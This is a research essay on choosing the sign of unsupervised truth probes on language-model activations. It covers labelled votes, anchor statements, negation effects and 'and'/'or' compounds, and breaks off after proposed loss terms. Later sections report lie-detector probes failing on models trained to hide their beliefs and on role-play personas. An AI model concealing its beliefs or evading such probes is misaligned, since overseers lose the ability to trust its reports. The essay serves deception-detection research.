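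Platt scaling turns a score s into a probability σ(αs + β). It chooses α and β to minimise the cross-entropy on the labelled examples, a loss that penalises confident mistakes heavily. If α is negative, a high score means "No", so the fit has reversed the direction.

Platt scaling always chooses the same sign as the comparison of means, so an outlier like the −9 above can make it disagree with the AUROC. At α = 0, every question gets the same probability, and the best β makes it equal to the share of "Yes" answers. At that point, the slope of the loss with respect to α is proportional to the mean "No" score minus the mean "Yes" score. The loss is convex (it has a single valley), so the best α is positive exactly when the "Yes" mean is higher.

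The main software for these methods uses the same technique. *CCS-Lib* (Laurito, Belrose and colleagues, 2025) describes a Python package with the original version of CCS and an enhanced one, which adds learnable Platt scaling parameters "to avoid the problem of sign ambiguity". Platt scaling is fitted to labels, so the enhanced version adds labels to an otherwise unsupervised method without changing what CCS itself can determine. The labels also set more than the sign, because β moves the cut-off between "Yes" and "No" and can raise accuracy even when the sign was already right. Neither parameter changes the AUROC as long as α is positive.

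By default, the package runs VINC, which is VINC-S without the supervision term. VINC's direction is also an eigenvector, so it too needs an outside source for its sign.

### Naming groups one has already found

Castelli and Cover studied this situation in *On the exponential value of labeled samples* (1995) and in further work the next year. They considered points drawn from a mixture of two distributions, one for each class. With enough unlabelled points, one can work out the two distributions, but not which class each belongs to. They found that once the distributions are known, the error from assigning them to classes falls exponentially with the number of labels. The bound derived above also falls exponentially, since each extra label multiplies it by a constant factor below one.

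For a truth probe, we can write out the expected error in full. A direction with accuracy a makes errors at a rate of 1 − a when the sign is right and a when it is wrong, so if P is the chance of choosing the wrong sign,

expected error = (1 − a) + P × (2a − 1)

If a direction is 75% accurate with the correct sign, guessing the sign gives an expected error of 50%. Choosing the sign with one labelled example lowers this to 37.5%, with five to 30.2%, with eleven to 26.7% and with twenty-one to 25.3%. The first label reduces the expected error as much as all later ones combined. More labels can't bring it below 25%, because they are used only to choose the sign and don't change the direction.

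Error falls more slowly with the number of labels, k, when learning a direction than when choosing its sign. In standard statistical models, the excess error of a learned direction shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/k, so doubling the labels roughly halves it. Doubling the labels squares the bound on P, the probability of choosing the wrong sign, so a bound of 1% with 37 labels becomes 0.01% with 74.

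All of this assumes that the groups correspond to true and false statements. Sinha and Belkin, in *The Value of Labeled and Unlabeled Examples when the Model is Imperfect*, describe the simplest and best-understood case as an identifiable mixture, meaning that the unlabelled data alone determine the components, in which each class comes from one pure component. Activations are not guaranteed to fit this case, because the most prominent groups may reflect political leaning, sentiment or a name in the prompt. Using the labels to name the groups would then attach "true" and "false" to whichever of those groups fit best.

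Like EleutherAI, Mallen and colleagues trained probes on easy Alice questions and tested them on hard Bob questions. A probe trained on Bob's wrong answers had an average AUROC of 0.53, and one trained on correct answers in Alice's contexts had 0.87. CCS and contrast PCA each recovered 54% of that gap. When both methods were instead trained on all the examples, without labels, CCS recovered 15% and contrast PCA 36%. Mallen and colleagues had used Alice's correct labels to set the sign in that setting, so a shortage of labels for the sign can't explain the drop, and the extra unlabelled data had made the directions worse.

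### Is it still unsupervised?

Someone who chose these methods to avoid human labels may object that even one label defeats the purpose. The literature partly supports this. Mallen and colleagues call CCS "largely unsupervised", and *Surely You're Lying, Mr. Model*, by Bashkansky, Loughridge and Tang, uses the logic of "and" to make it "fully unsupervised", which implies that the usual version is not. A method that needs labels isn't strictly unsupervised, but whether that matters depends on what the labels can change.

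There are 2³⁷ ways to label 37 yes-no questions, about 137 billion, but the orientation step can only choose between two probes, θ and −θ. If a rater's misconceptions make five of the 37 labels wrong, the margin of the vote changes a little, and the probe's answers to those five questions stay the same unless the sign flips for every question. A supervised probe can learn the rater's mistakes, because activations have a thousand or more dimensions, and in that many dimensions a linear probe can almost always fit 37 points perfectly however they are labelled.

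That protection covers only the sign. Picking the random start with the lowest CCS loss uses no labels, but Mallen and colleagues chose the layer by AUROC on labelled validation data, and Canavan and colleagues used the layer where CCS performed best on a standard set of mathematics problems. Choosing both a layer from 32 and its sign takes six bits instead of one, and a small orientation set is too small to make that choice reliably. If none of the 32 layers carries any information and their errors are independent, there is still an 89% chance that at least one will get nine or more of 11 labels right under one of its two signs.

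Choosing the sign can also take more than one bit of label information in practice. Burns and colleagues took the better of the two labellings for each test set, which amounts to one bit for every combination of model and dataset, or 60 in all. They did the same when they trained CCS on one dataset and tested it on another, so a direction trained on product reviews could have pointed one way on film reviews and the other way on common-sense questions without lowering its measured accuracy. A method uses a single bit only if its sign is fixed once for all tasks.

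Laurito and colleagues argue that separating what a model knows from its representation of what humans believe sometimes requires avoiding human labels altogether. If an unsupervised method has found a direction that tracks human belief, human labels will agree with it almost perfectly, so the researcher will be confident in the sign and won't notice the confusion. But the labels did not cause the confusion, since the direction was fixed before anyone labelled anything. Labels would do damage if the researcher used them to choose between a truth direction and a belief direction, because they would favour the belief direction wherever people are mistaken.

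Anyone with 37 good labels could use them to train a supervised probe instead of choosing the sign of an unsupervised one. *Correctness Is a Direction* needed only fifty. In Mallen and colleagues' main test, the best supervised probe recovered 75% of the gap, against 54% for the unsupervised ones. That comparison does not settle what to do with 37 labels, because the supervised probes had up to 4,000 training examples. The unsupervised probes also rarely switched to tracking Bob's wrong answers, and their performance on familiar questions predicted their performance on unfamiliar ones much better than it did for supervised probes. Training on the labels directly is probably better if they are plentiful, trustworthy and typical of the target questions. It makes more sense to use them to orient an unsupervised direction when they are scarce, or reliable on average but not individually.

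## Choosing the sign with statements whose truth is certain

Choosing the sign by vote requires someone who can correctly answer a sample of the target questions. Sometimes nobody can, for example when the targets are unsolved problems or disputed political claims, or when the available raters share a misconception. A researcher can instead use anchor statements that are certainly true or certainly false, such as "2 + 2 = 4" and "Paris is in Spain".

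The direction still comes from the unlabelled target questions. The researcher turns each anchor into a contrast pair, scores it at the same layer and position as the targets, and chooses the sign that gives the higher AUROC on the anchors. Researchers can reuse the same anchors across many projects, and the anchors' labels are almost never wrong.

But anchors are not a random sample of the targets, so the method adds an assumption: the sign that is right for the anchors is also right for the targets. Suppose the anchors give the wrong sign for statements like themselves with probability P, and that the right sign for such statements is wrong for the targets with probability q. If the two events are independent,

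P(wrong sign on the targets) = P(1 − q) + q(1 − P)

With P at 1% and q at 10%, the risk is 10.8%. Adding anchors until P is 0.01% only lowers the risk to 10.0%. A few dozen anchors are usually enough, as with any labelled examples. After that, it is more useful to lower q by making the anchors resemble the targets.

### Designing the anchors

Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, built sets of true and false statements that are a good model for anchors. They wanted simple, uncontroversial and unambiguous statements, so that a failure would not just mean that the model lacked the knowledge. For statements like "The city of Baghdad is in China", they used only cities with more than 500,000 people and left out city-states and cities that shared a name with another listed city. Each city appeared in one true and one false statement. They drew the false countries in proportion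 to how often each country appeared in the true statements, so that a sentence ending in "China" was no more likely to be true than any other. For a set of Spanish translations, Marks, who speaks Spanish, deleted by hand the words with several possible translations.

These precautions keep the last word of a sentence from giving away its truth. Other features can still stand in for truth, and removing them takes negated statements as well as affirmed ones. Four statements about Paris show why:

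| Statement | True? | True without "not"? | Contains "not"? | Likely text? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Paris is in Spain | no | no | no | no |
| Paris is not in Spain | yes | no | yes | no |
| Paris is not in France | no | yes | yes | yes |

The last column makes sense because a language model that has read "The city of Paris is not in" still tends to continue with "France". Marks and Tegmark measured the correlation between a statement's truth and the log probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigned to it. The correlation was 0.85 for statements about cities and −0.63 for their negated versions, and 0.95 for translations and −0.89 for their negated versions.

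If the anchors include only the top two rows, a direction that tracks likely text orders them exactly as a truth direction would. The researcher would confidently label its ends "true" and "false", but the labels would be reversed for negated targets. If the anchors include all four rows in equal numbers, each of the other columns matches the truth column in only two rows, so a direction that tracks one of those features has an AUROC of about 0.5 on the anchors. Using only true affirmed statements and false negated ones would be worse than leaving negation out, because the word "not" would predict falsehood perfectly.

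Negated anchors are awkward in an English yes-no format because people disagree about what "Yes" means in reply to "Is Paris not in Spain?" A wording such as "Is the following statement correct? Paris is not in Spain." avoids the problem. The targets should use the same wording, because a direction fitted to one format may pick up different features in another. The token at which activations are read also matters. When Marks and Tegmark read them at the last word instead of the full stop, the main directions sometimes grouped statements by that word, so sentences ending in "China" clustered together whether or not they were true.

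Anchor statements from several topics are better than anchors from one. In *Truth is Universal*, Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024) removed the two main truth-related directions from a model's activations. A linear classifier could still separate true from false statements about cities, but it no longer worked on other topics. So some of what looks like truth within a topic is specific to that topic, and anchors about cities alone could set the sign of the wrong feature.

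Even carefully chosen anchors are no better than other human labels for distinguishing a direction for "true" from one for "widely believed". Marks and Tegmark acknowledge this limit in their own data. If a direction tracks popular belief, the sign chosen with anchors will be wrong for widely believed falsehoods such as "Humans use only a tenth of their brains".

### Why false anchors alone can name the wrong group

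Collecting only obvious falsehoods and calling whichever group holds most of them "false" can give the wrong sign. Suppose group A holds 90% of the true statements and 60% of the false ones, and group B holds the rest. On a balanced set, naming group A "true" gives 65% accuracy, since it gets 90% of the true statements and 40% of the false ones right, while the opposite naming gives 35%. But most of the obvious falsehoods fall in group A, so a researcher who uses only those names group A "false".

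More anchors of the same kind make the mistake more likely. With 21 false anchors, the majority falls in group A about 83% of the time, and with 101, about 98%. True anchors alone would give the right answer here, because 90% of them fall in A. But they fail when A holds 40% of the true statements and 10% of the false ones. Most true anchors then fall in B, which also holds 90% of the false statements. Without anchors of both kinds, the researcher can't tell which case applies.

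The groups are lopsided in this example because the cut-off is in the wrong place. Group A contains 90% of the true anchors and 60% of the false ones. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, these shares correspond to an AUROC of about 0.77, so the direction itself is reasonably good. Comparing the two shares removes the effect of the cut-off and shows that true anchors fall in group A more often than false ones.

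Counting right and wrong answers also works if there are similar numbers of true and false anchors. With 10 of each, calling A "true" classifies about 13 of the 20 correctly. With 10 true anchors and 60 false ones, it classifies about 33 correctly and the wrong naming classifies the other 37 correctly, so counting gives the wrong sign. In this example, the method fails when there are more than four false anchors for every true one.

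Normalisation causes another problem for one-sided anchors. If the anchors are all false and the researcher normalises them with their own averages, their differences average exactly zero, so their mean score is zero along every direction and can't be used to choose the sign. If the researcher uses the targets' averages instead, any difference in wording between anchors and targets shifts the scores, and that shift can outweigh the effect of truth. With both true and false anchors, the shift affects them equally and cancels when their scores are compared.

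There is also evidence that models don't represent falsehood as the exact opposite of truth. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) fitted separate directions for "is true" and "is false" in 16 models. The cosine similarity between the two directions was above −1, the value for exact opposites, and was further above it for the probe that generalised better. False anchors may therefore measure something that true anchors would not.

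### Affirmed and negated statements

The assumption that the sign carries over is known to be weak for negated statements. Azaria and Mitchell trained a small neural network to recognise true statements from a model's activations, using only affirmative statements. According to Bürger and colleagues, Levinstein and Herrmann then showed that the network failed on negated statements, and concluded that it had learned a feature that correlated with truth only in the training data.

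Bürger and colleagues explained the failure with two directions. They collected statements on six topics, such as the locations of cities and the symbols of chemical elements, added a negated version of each, and read the activations of LLaMA3-8B at the last position. They then approximated each activation as

activation ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the average for the topic, τ is 1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and p is 1 for an affirmed statement and −1 for a negated one. The vector t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmed and negated statements. The vector t_P is sensitive to polarity, which is whether a statement is affirmed or negated. It points from false to true for affirmed statements and from true to false for negated ones.

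In effect, t_P indicates whether the statement would be true with any "not" removed. "Paris is in Spain" has τ = −1 and p = 1, and "Paris is not in Spain" has τ = 1 and p = −1, so τp is −1 for both. Schouten and Bloem later used an eigenvector method to find a direction of this kind in Llama-2-7b without labels.

To test the two directions, Bürger and colleagues fitted them on all topics but one and measured the AUROC on the topic left out. Along t_G, the AUROC was close to 1 for both affirmed and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmed statements and close to 0 for negated ones, so negation reversed which end of t_P meant "true". They found similar pairs of directions in models from the Gemma, Mistral and LLaMA families.

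The formula gives an exact condition for when a sign chosen on affirmed anchors fails on negated targets. If we project it onto any direction w and leave out the topic average, the score is

τ (w·t_G + p w·t_P)

The correct sign for affirmed statements is the sign of w·t_G + w·t_P, and for negated statements it is the sign of w·t_G − w·t_P. The two signs differ exactly when w·t_P is larger in absolute value than w·t_G. If w·t_G is 1 and w·t_P is 2, for example, true affirmed statements score 3 and false ones −3, while true negated statements score −1 and false ones 1. Choosing the sign with "2 + 2 = 4" and "Paris is in Spain", which are both affirmed, then gives the right sign for affirmed targets and the wrong one for all negated targets.

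Mixing affirmed and negated anchors does not fix this direction. The pooled anchors have a respectable AUROC of 0.75, but the AUROC is 1 for the affirmed anchors and 0 for the negated ones. A researcher should therefore compute the AUROC separately for each form and topic, and trust a single sign only if it is the same for every group.

How much this can harm an unsupervised probe depends on its contrast pairs. If each pair consists of a statement and its negation, then after the averages are subtracted, the formula gives τt_G + τt_P for the affirmed half and −τt_G + τt_P for the negated half. Their difference is 2τt_G, so contrast PCA finds only the general direction. Their sum is 2τt_P, so training CCS to make the projected sum zero also pushes it away from t_P. If a pair differs only in the answer, "Yes" or "No", then "not" appears in both halves or in neither. If the formula also holds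 for such texts, a probe fitted to affirmed questions finds t_G + t_P, which can change sign on negated ones.

The protection is weaker in practice than in the formula. *Truth-value judgment in language models* (Schouten, Bloem and colleagues, 2024) reports that Levinstein and Herrmann also reproduced CCS, and found that the probes they tested did not generalise to negated data even when trained on it. Bürger and colleagues paired each statement with its negation and got an average CCS accuracy of 84.8% on unseen topics, with a standard deviation of 6.4 points over training runs, compared with 94.6% for logistic regression with labels. The formula leaves out much of what activations contain, and the two truth directions accounted for only about 10% of the variance in the raw activations.

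### Detecting a reversal without labels

Polarity-Aware CCS, a method from Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal (2025), in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models*, looks for this kind of inconsistency without using labels. Its statements are harmful or safe instead of false or true, for example "Men should not show vulnerability" and "Men can show vulnerability and be respected". Each statement gets a "Yes" and a "No" ending, which makes four texts per pair. Write p₁ and p₂ for the probe's outputs on the safe statement with "Yes" and with "No", and p₃ and p₄ for its outputs on the harmful statement with "Yes" and with "No". Then

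polar consistency = ½ [(p₁ − p₄)² + (p₂ − p₃)²] × sign(p₁ − p₃) × sign(p₄ − p₂)

Agreeing with the safe statement should be much like rejecting the harmful one, so p₁ should be close to p₄ and p₂ close to p₃. For each ending, a sign factor of 1 or −1 shows which statement the probe favours. If the probe favours the safe statement under one ending and the harmful statement under the other, the result is negative, and Sadiekh and colleagues call the case inverted. In their simulated illustration, p₁ to p₄ are 0.74, 0.26, 0.84 and 0.46. The squared differences average ½ (0.28² + 0.58²) = 0.21, and the sign factors differ, so polar consistency is −0.21.

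The measure does not count a probe as inverted if only its sign is backwards. In the same simulated table, a probe that favours safe statements (0.92, 0.08, 0.11, 0.89) scores 0.001, and one that favours harmful statements (0.14, 0.86, 0.91, 0.09) scores 0.003. Reversing a probe's sign cannot change its score, because replacing every p with 1 − p leaves the squares unchanged and reverses both sign factors, so the product of the sign factors stays the same. The measure can show that no single sign fits a pair of statements, but choosing the sign still requires anchors or labels.

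A second measure, the contradiction index, is p₁p₃ + p₂p₄. It is high when the probe rates both a statement and its negation as true, or both as false. A probe that ignores "not" and gives 0.9 to "Yes" and 0.1 to "No" for both has an index of 0.81 + 0.01 = 0.82. A probe that gives 0.9 and 0.1 for the statement but 0.1 and 0.9 for its negation has an index of 0.18, and one that gives 0.5 to everything has an index of 0.5.

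Sadiekh and colleagues applied both measures to 16 models of up to nine billion parameters. To check that the measures responded to negation, they replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models this changed polar consistency by 0.274 on average and the contradiction index by 0.322, compared with 0.030 and 0.073 for a change in the style of the pairs. The probes were often poor, reaching 75% accuracy in 28% of the layers of the larger models and 1.6% of the layers of the smaller ones. In the layers that reached 75%, the median contradiction index was 0.41, closer to 0.5, which means undecided, than to 0.18. They did not count the inverted layers, so their results give little evidence of how common such reversals are.

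### Topics and layers

The sign can also reverse between statements that don't contain "not". Marks and Tegmark wrote statements such as "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four" and matching ones with "smaller". In LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for the "larger" statements was opposite to the one for the "smaller" statements. Anchors about which number is larger would therefore have given the wrong sign for targets about which is smaller. In LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds of statement separated in the same direction.

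Marks and Tegmark explain this with two features. One correlates with truth in both datasets, and the other correlates with truth in the first dataset but with falsehood in the second. If the second feature varies more strongly, it dominates the picture and the datasets look opposed. For the number statements, a feature for whether the first number is larger would behave this way, because it would be high for true "larger" statements and false "smaller" ones.

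A reversing feature may dominate even though the model also has a consistent one. Probes trained on both kinds of number statement were more than 95% accurate on Spanish translations in the 13B and 70B models. This is good evidence for the anchor assumption, because comparing numbers has little to do with vocabulary. Marks and Tegmark also trained probes on likely and unlikely text that contained no facts. These probes were accurate on some datasets, including the translations, but worse than chance on others, especially where likely text tends to be false. Choosing their sign on the translations would have given the wrong sign for those other datasets.

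The layer matters too. In the early layers of LLaMA-2-13B, the direction from false to true for statements about cities was opposite to the direction for their negations. The two directions were at right angles further on and lined up in later layers. When they are at right angles, the direction for one kind of statement carries no information about the other, so a sign chosen on affirmed anchors would be arbitrary for negated targets. This change across layers also limits the method of aligning probes from several layers by their agreement on unlabelled questions. If those questions are all affirmed, an early probe and a late one may agree on all of them and still disagree on every negated one.

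This evidence comes mostly from plots of one model family released in 2023. The reversals were milder in the largest model, but it would be risky to conclude that scale has removed the problem. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that truth probes also transfer worse to multi-step problems. Anchors like "2 + 2 = 4" may therefore be a poor guide for targets that require long calculations.

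### The text that comes before

A model's activations for a statement depend on everything that precedes it, and anchors usually stand alone while targets may follow a document or a conversation. Schouten and colleagues measured the effect of preceding text by giving four models, with 7 or 13 billion parameters, a premise followed by a hypothesis. They compared a probe's output on the hypothesis with and without the premise. On hypotheses that were answers to school science questions, a logistic regression probe on Llama2-7b, trained without premises, gave an average output of 0.50 with no premise, 0.78 after premises that supported the answer, and 0.24 after premises that contradicted it.

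Those changes are reasonable, but the probe's output also changed when it should not have. Schouten and colleagues replaced the premises with unrelated ones, or with random characters, and divided the resulting shift by the shift that the real premises caused. The ratio was 0.90 for unrelated premises and 1.04 for random characters, so irrelevant text shifted the output about as much as relevant information did. Training the probe with premises present lowered these ratios to 0.58 and 0.52, respectively.

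These effects shift the probe's output without reversing the direction. If irrelevant text moves every score by the same amount, the ranking and the correct sign don't change, but a majority vote with a fixed cut-off could still choose the wrong sign. If the shift varies from question to question, it adds noise to the ranking. Either way, a researcher can remove much of the difference between anchors and targets by placing the same text before both.

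Text that makes claims of its own is harder to handle. In the later layers of the instruction-tuned version of OLMo-7B, the probe's output depended more on whether the premise was affirmed or denied than it did in the base version. Schouten and colleagues suggest that instruction tuning makes a model more likely to treat earlier assertions as true, even when they conflict with the model's own assessment. If so, after a document full of false claims, the probe's "true" might mean "true according to the document", while for anchors placed outside the document it would still mean true in the ordinary sense.

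Bürger and colleagues trained probes only on simple affirmed and negated factual statements, then tested them on LLaMA3-8B's replies in role-play scenarios, such as an estate agent selling a house with termites. On 104 clearly honest or clearly dishonest replies, their supervised method was 93.8% accurate, so the sign carried over to role-play. CCS was 73% accurate, with a standard deviation of 12 points. However, each scenario came in one version with a reason to lie and one without, so a probe could gain accuracy just by telling the two kinds of prompt apart.

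von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, a team that includes Bürger, removed that help. They collected 8,916 replies from three models playing characters whose beliefs contradict the facts, such as a conspiracy theorist, and tested eight earlier probes. Many failed, particularly when correct and incorrect answers came from the same character. Failure can mean chance-level scores as well as reversed ones, so this does not show that the sign flips under a persona. It does mean that anchors tested outside the role-play cannot vouch for the sign inside it.

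### From easy questions to hard ones

EleutherAI ran the most direct test of the assumption behind anchors on the Alice and Bob models, known as the Quirky Models, one for each of 12 tasks. Alice's easy questions serve as anchors because people can check them and the model answers them honestly. Bob's hard questions resemble the targets a researcher cares about, where labels are scarce and the model's answers are unreliable.

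Averaged over layers, the AUROCs on the hard questions ranged from 0.611 for contrast PCA to 0.648 for the best VINC-S settings. The difference between the average true and average false activation scored 0.63, which is the most informative result about the sign. That direction points from false to true by construction, so its sign comes entirely from the easy questions, and an AUROC above 0.5 means that on average it still pointed the right way on the hard ones. EleutherAI does not specify which labelled examples set the sign for contrast PCA and VINC-S.

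An average can hide reversals in individual tasks. Twelve tasks with an AUROC of 0.648 each have the same average as ten tasks at 0.75 and two at 0.14, but in the second case the sign would be badly wrong for two tasks. EleutherAI reports only averages over the tasks, which can't distinguish these cases. Averaging over layers makes the results even harder to interpret, because it mixes layers that carry little information about truth with layers that carry a lot.

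The benchmark is also poor at detecting a sign that is right where Bob is right and reversed where he errs. Because his answers are a mix of right and wrong, a probe with such a sign would score near chance rather than well below it. The probe that Mallen and colleagues trained on Bob's answers did score close to chance.

Later models trained to hide their beliefs have been even harder for probes. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, built 13 such models and used their written reasoning to check that they believed the opposite of what they said. Every activation-based detector did much worse on these models than on models that were merely prompted to lie. For targets of this kind, a few trustworthy labels on the targets themselves, if available, are better evidence about the sign than any number of anchors.

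## Choosing the sign with "and" and "or"

A third method joins the target statements themselves with "and" and "or". Unlike labelled examples, it doesn't require someone who can answer some of the target questions, and unlike anchors, it doesn't require the right sign for the anchors to be right for the targets too. It relies on the fact that swapping true and false turns "and" into "or" but leaves the rule for negation unchanged.

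### Joining statements from opposite groups

Suppose a probe has put "Paris is in France" in group A and "Paris is in Spain" in group B, and we don't know which group is the true one. Burns and colleagues point out that if the probe has separated true from false correctly, exactly one of the two statements is true. Joining them with "and" therefore gives a false statement, and joining them with "or" gives a true one. We can work this out without knowing where Paris is. We then run both compound statements through the same probe, and the group it puts the "or" statement in should be the true one.

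| "Paris is in France and Paris is in Spain" | "Paris is in France or Paris is in Spain" | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| group B | group A | A is the true group |
| group A | group B | B is the true group |
| group A | group A | none |
| group B | group B | none |

Combining two statements from the same group would not help choose the sign. If both are true, their "and" and "or" compounds are both true, and if both are false, both compounds are false. Either way, the compounds should land in the same group as their parts.

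Burns and colleagues describe the method as "completely unsupervised". Nobody labels the statements, so a rater's misconceptions can't affect the result, but the researcher uses knowledge of what "and" means to choose the sign. Suppose a language has two joining words, "ka" and "mo", one meaning "and" and the other "or", and the researcher doesn't know which is which. If the "ka" sentences are in group B and the "mo" sentences are in group A, then either "ka" means "and" and group A is the true group, or "ka" means "or" and group B is the true group. Both readings fit every sentence, so the sign remains unknown.

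The method also assumes that the model works out whether the compound is true. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) breaks this into three tasks: judging each part, interpreting the joining word, and combining the results. Burns and colleagues say that a model must actually evaluate a statement's truth as well as be able to, and that it is unclear when this happens. The method further assumes that the same end of the direction means "true" for compound and simple statements. Anchors rely on a similar assumption, but here the compound and simple statements always share a topic and differ only in form.

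### How many pairs it takes

Suppose the probe is 75% accurate on simple statements with the right sign, half the statements are true, and the errors are independent. Then 75% of the statements it labels true are true, and so are 25% of those it labels false. An "and" statement that joins one from each group is true only if both parts are, which happens 0.75 × 0.25 ≈ 19% of the time. The other 81% are false, as they should be.

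Most of that 81% comes from the meaning of "and". If the groups were random, 75% of the conjunctions would still be false, because two statements that are each true half the time are both true only a quarter of the time. What matters more is how well the probe reads compounds. If a share f of the conjunctions are false and the probe reads compounds with accuracy r, a conjunction lands in the false group with probability

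f r + (1 − f)(1 − r)

With f at 0.8125 and r at 0.75, each pair is a vote for the right sign with probability 0.656. By the bound derived for labelled examples, 95 pairs are enough to keep the risk of choosing the wrong sign to 1%. If the probe is only 60% accurate on compounds, the probability falls to 0.5625 and the bound rises to 590 pairs. An exact calculation gives a little over 50 pairs in the first case and about 340 in the second.

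These pairs need no labels, but each one uses two statements. If no statement is reused, 95 pairs take 190 statements and 590 pairs take 1,180. Reusing statements makes the votes dependent, because one misplaced statement affects every pair that contains it.

Errors on a compound and its parts may also be related, which can help. Suppose the probe puts "Paris is in Spain" in the true group because the model has the geography wrong. The model would still treat "Paris is in France and Paris is in Spain" as false, so the vote is right despite the wrong grouping. If all grouping errors were like this, each vote would be right 75% of the time and the bound would fall to 37 pairs. But if the probe systematically misclassifies compounds, adding pairs only increases confidence in the wrong sign.

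### Comparing "and" with "or"

The disjunctions ("or" statements) are a control for this problem. If conjunctions and disjunctions mostly fall in the same group, the probe is probably reacting to the form of the sentence, such as its length or its two clauses, and the test can't determine the sign. Someone who looked only at the conjunctions would see a clear majority in one group and mistake it for evidence of the sign.

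This control works on totals, not on single pairs. With 75% accuracy on both simple and compound statements, a pair's conjunction and disjunction land in the same group 47% of the time even when the method is working. Across all pairs, though, about 66% of the conjunctions and 34% of the disjunctions should land in the false group. If 80% of each do, the probe is responding to form.

Unbalanced labels can also put both kinds of compound in the same group. Suppose 90% of the target statements are true, and the probe is 75% accurate on true and false statements alike. Then 96% of the true group is true, but 75% of the false group also consists of true statements, which the probe misplaced. About 72% of the conjunctions are true, so most of them land in the true group, and a vote based on conjunctions alone would label that group "false".

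Comparing conjunctions with disjunctions still gives the right answer. In this example, 61% of the conjunctions and 75% of the disjunctions fall in the true group. "A or B" is true whenever "A and B" is, so disjunctions are true at least as often as conjunctions, whatever the mix of statements. The better rule is therefore to call a group "true" if it receives a larger share of the disjunctions than of the conjunctions. This comparison also cancels any effect that all compound sentences share.

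It doesn't cancel the effect of the words "and" and "or" themselves. A direction that partly tracks which word is present would separate the two kinds of sentence perfectly well without tracking truth. Pairs from the same group are useful here after all, because their two compounds usually have the same truth value. With all the accuracies at 75% and balanced labels, the true group should receive a share of the disjunctions 31 points larger than its share of the conjunctions when the pairs come from opposite groups. When the pairs come from the same group, the gap should be only 19 points. If the probe is reacting to the words alone, the two gaps should be equal. With accuracy a on simple statements, the expected difference between the gaps is

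(2a − 1)² (2r − 1)

For these accuracies the difference is 0.125, which is small, so it takes about 300 pairs of each kind to reduce the risk of getting its sign wrong to 1%. At 60% accuracy on both simple and compound statements, the difference is only 0.008, which is too small for the check to be practical.

Normalisation can also remove the difference between the mean scores for "and" and "or" questions. Burns and colleagues subtract the averages separately for each prompt wording. If a researcher treats the two kinds of question as two wordings, each set's scores will average exactly zero, as with anchors that are all false, and their means can't be used to choose the sign. Pooling the two kinds before subtracting the averages avoids this, because in the balanced case 19% of the conjunctions and 81% of the disjunctions are true, and half of the pooled set is therefore true.

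### Whether probes can read compound statements

Probes trained with labels can classify compound statements fairly well. Bao and colleagues trained four kinds of probe on the activations of Llama-3.1-8B (2024) for simple statements, both affirmed and negated, then tested them on conjunctions and disjunctions of affirmed statements about the same facts. All four had an AUROC above 0.5 on both, which is how Bao and colleagues define success. That is a low standard for a classifier, but it is the right one for the sign, because it means that the end that meant "true" for simple statements also meant "true" for compounds.

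The probes did better on conjunctions than on disjunctions for three topics: animal classes, chemical element symbols and Spanish translations. Bao and colleagues suggest that disjunctions may be harder for the model to interpret. Their main evidence on compound statements comes from this one model, and results from other models may differ, as they did for negation. When trained on affirmed statements and tested on negated ones, their probes failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B but succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct.

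Bürger and colleagues also found that a direction learned from affirmed and negated statements works well on conjunctions and disjunctions. Compound statements seemed to add a little structure of their own. After the two main truth-related directions were removed, the classifier worked only on the topic it was trained on, but adding conjunctions to its training set made it work on compounds about other topics. This extra structure improved accuracy only marginally when the main directions were present.

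Unsupervised probes are a harder case. An informal study posted on an online forum trained CCS on single proposed answers from TruthfulQA, a set of 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It then tested whether CCS could judge the correctness of single answers, and of two answers to the same question joined with "and" or "or". Each of the three test sets had about 1,600 items, half of them correct. The study used two 70-billion-parameter models from 2023 and 2024.

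| Accuracy, % | Single answers | "And" | "Or" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B, CCS | 75.9 | 74.8 | 63.8 |
| Llama 2 70B, random directions | 60.2 | 58.4 | 56.4 |
| Llama 3 70B, CCS | 75.9 | 75.0 | 61.0 |
| Llama 3 70B, random directions | 65.4 | 57.3 | 55.1 |

Random directions are the right baseline for probes like CCS. *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* argues that comparing them with 50% guessing is misleading, because random probes do better than that. On Llama 3, CCS beat random directions by about 18 points on conjunctions but only 6 on disjunctions. Logistic regression with labels reached about 97% on every set, so the activations did contain the answers to the "or" questions, and the problem seems to be the direction CCS found.

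With the Llama 3 accuracies, the formula above gives about 92 pairs for a vote based on conjunctions and about 470 for one based on disjunctions. The study attributes the weak results on disjunctions to the ambiguity of "or", which can mean "one or both" or "one but not both". This ambiguity should matter less for the sign, because if exactly one of the two statements is true, the disjunction is true on either reading. It does matter when the grouping is wrong. At 75% grouping accuracy, 81% of the disjunctions are true on the first reading and 62.5% on the second.

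Using these figures to support the sign test has a larger problem. A random direction is as likely as its opposite, and their two accuracies add up to 100%, so random directions should average 50%. An average of 55% or more suggests that the study kept the better sign for each test. If it did the same for CCS, a probe could score 75% on single answers with one sign and 75% on conjunctions with the other. The sign test would then fail even though both accuracies look good. Using labels to fix the sign on single answers, then checking whether accuracy on the compounds stays above 50% with that sign, would settle this.

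In a 2023 workshop paper, Bashkansky and colleagues used conjunctions to choose the sign that CCS leaves open. They also investigated why CCS performs poorly on autoregressive models, which predict each word from the words before it, as nearly all current chat models do. The sign test needs more pairs when CCS is less accurate. On GPT-J, the autoregressive model that Burns and colleagues tested, CCS was 61.7% accurate. If it were equally accurate on compounds, the bound would require about 600 pairs.

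### Building the rule into the loss

Instead of voting afterwards, a researcher can add the rule for "and" to the CCS loss. Let p₁ and p₂ be the probe's probabilities for two statements, and p_and and p_or its probabilities for the two compounds. The forum study proposes, but does not test, two extra terms:

"and" term = (p_and − p₁p₂)²

"or" term = (p_or − p₁ − p₂ + p₁p₂)²

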